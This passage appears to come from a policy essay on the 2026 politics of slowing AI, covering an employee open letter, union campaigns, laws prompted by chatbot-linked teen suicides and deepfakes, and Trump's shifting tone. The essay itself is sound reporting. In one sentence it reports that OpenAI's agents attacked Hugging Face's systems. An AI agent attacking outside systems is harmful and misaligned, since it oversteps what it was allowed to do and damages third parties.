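More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that called for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974, they knew the technology well and had something to lose from a slowdown. But Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments, while the AI employees kept working and asked their government to make a slowdown possible. They were also a small minority of AI company employees,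 since Google alone employs more than 180,000 people.

Within two months of the letter, several company heads called for a slowdown. The letter may have made that easier by showing them that some of their own staff would support one, though the companies' security failures that summer gave them another reason. By early December the letter had not led to a law.

Unions have mainly tried to protect jobs. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, twice got California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Newsom vetoed both. According to Mills, younger union members in Michigan told the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo how much they feared for their careers. Unions could become a powerful ally for people who want to slow AI down, but their aims differ. Requiring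 human drivers wouldn't stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, and drivers could still lose their jobs to a safe model.

### Victims with names

AI has already harmed identifiable people, and politicians have responded. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Their parents sued the companies and testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following month, Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

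Congress has also acted to protect identifiable victims. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Teenage girls whose classmates had made such images of them campaigned for the act. Europe has also banned AI tools for making these images.

Regulators can act even faster when a company needs their permission. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials believed the company had withheld information about the accident.

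The most alarming incidents with frontier models have not produced victims like these. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the main victim was another technology company. Such an attack may worry people, but it leaves no grieving parents to testify at a legislative hearing. Layoffs could produce many more identifiable victims, although Mamo acknowledged that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a layoff. So far, victims have prompted changes to the law on chatbots, fake images and cars, but not on the pace of frontier development.

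### Why Trump changed his tone

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 29 September he signed the White House accord with six companies, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

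Trump had electoral reasons to sound more cautious. In late September 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republican candidates were also facing attacks over data centres. But public opinion cannot easily explain the timing, because Americans had been just as worried about the pace of AI in February. Trump also did not become stricter after his party's defeat. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

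Events explain the administration's actions better than they explain its words. Fear of hacking had led it to arrange tests and restrict models by June, months before Trump began to talk about guardrails. He also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the task force, which suggests security worried him. But Trump called the risks a hoax after the summer's security failures, so those failures alone did not change his tone.

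Company leaders and advisers may account for the rest. Once the heads of the leading AI developers supported a slowdown, Trump, who had promised to help the industry, could ask for safeguards without appearing to oppose it. Not all of his advisers wanted stricter rules, and Sacks was still attacking Amodei's proposals in December. Most likely, security incidents made officials more cautious, the companies' support made caution politically easy, and the coming election gave Trump a reason to talk about it. His policy changed less than his tone. The accord is voluntary, and he still opposes strict regulation.
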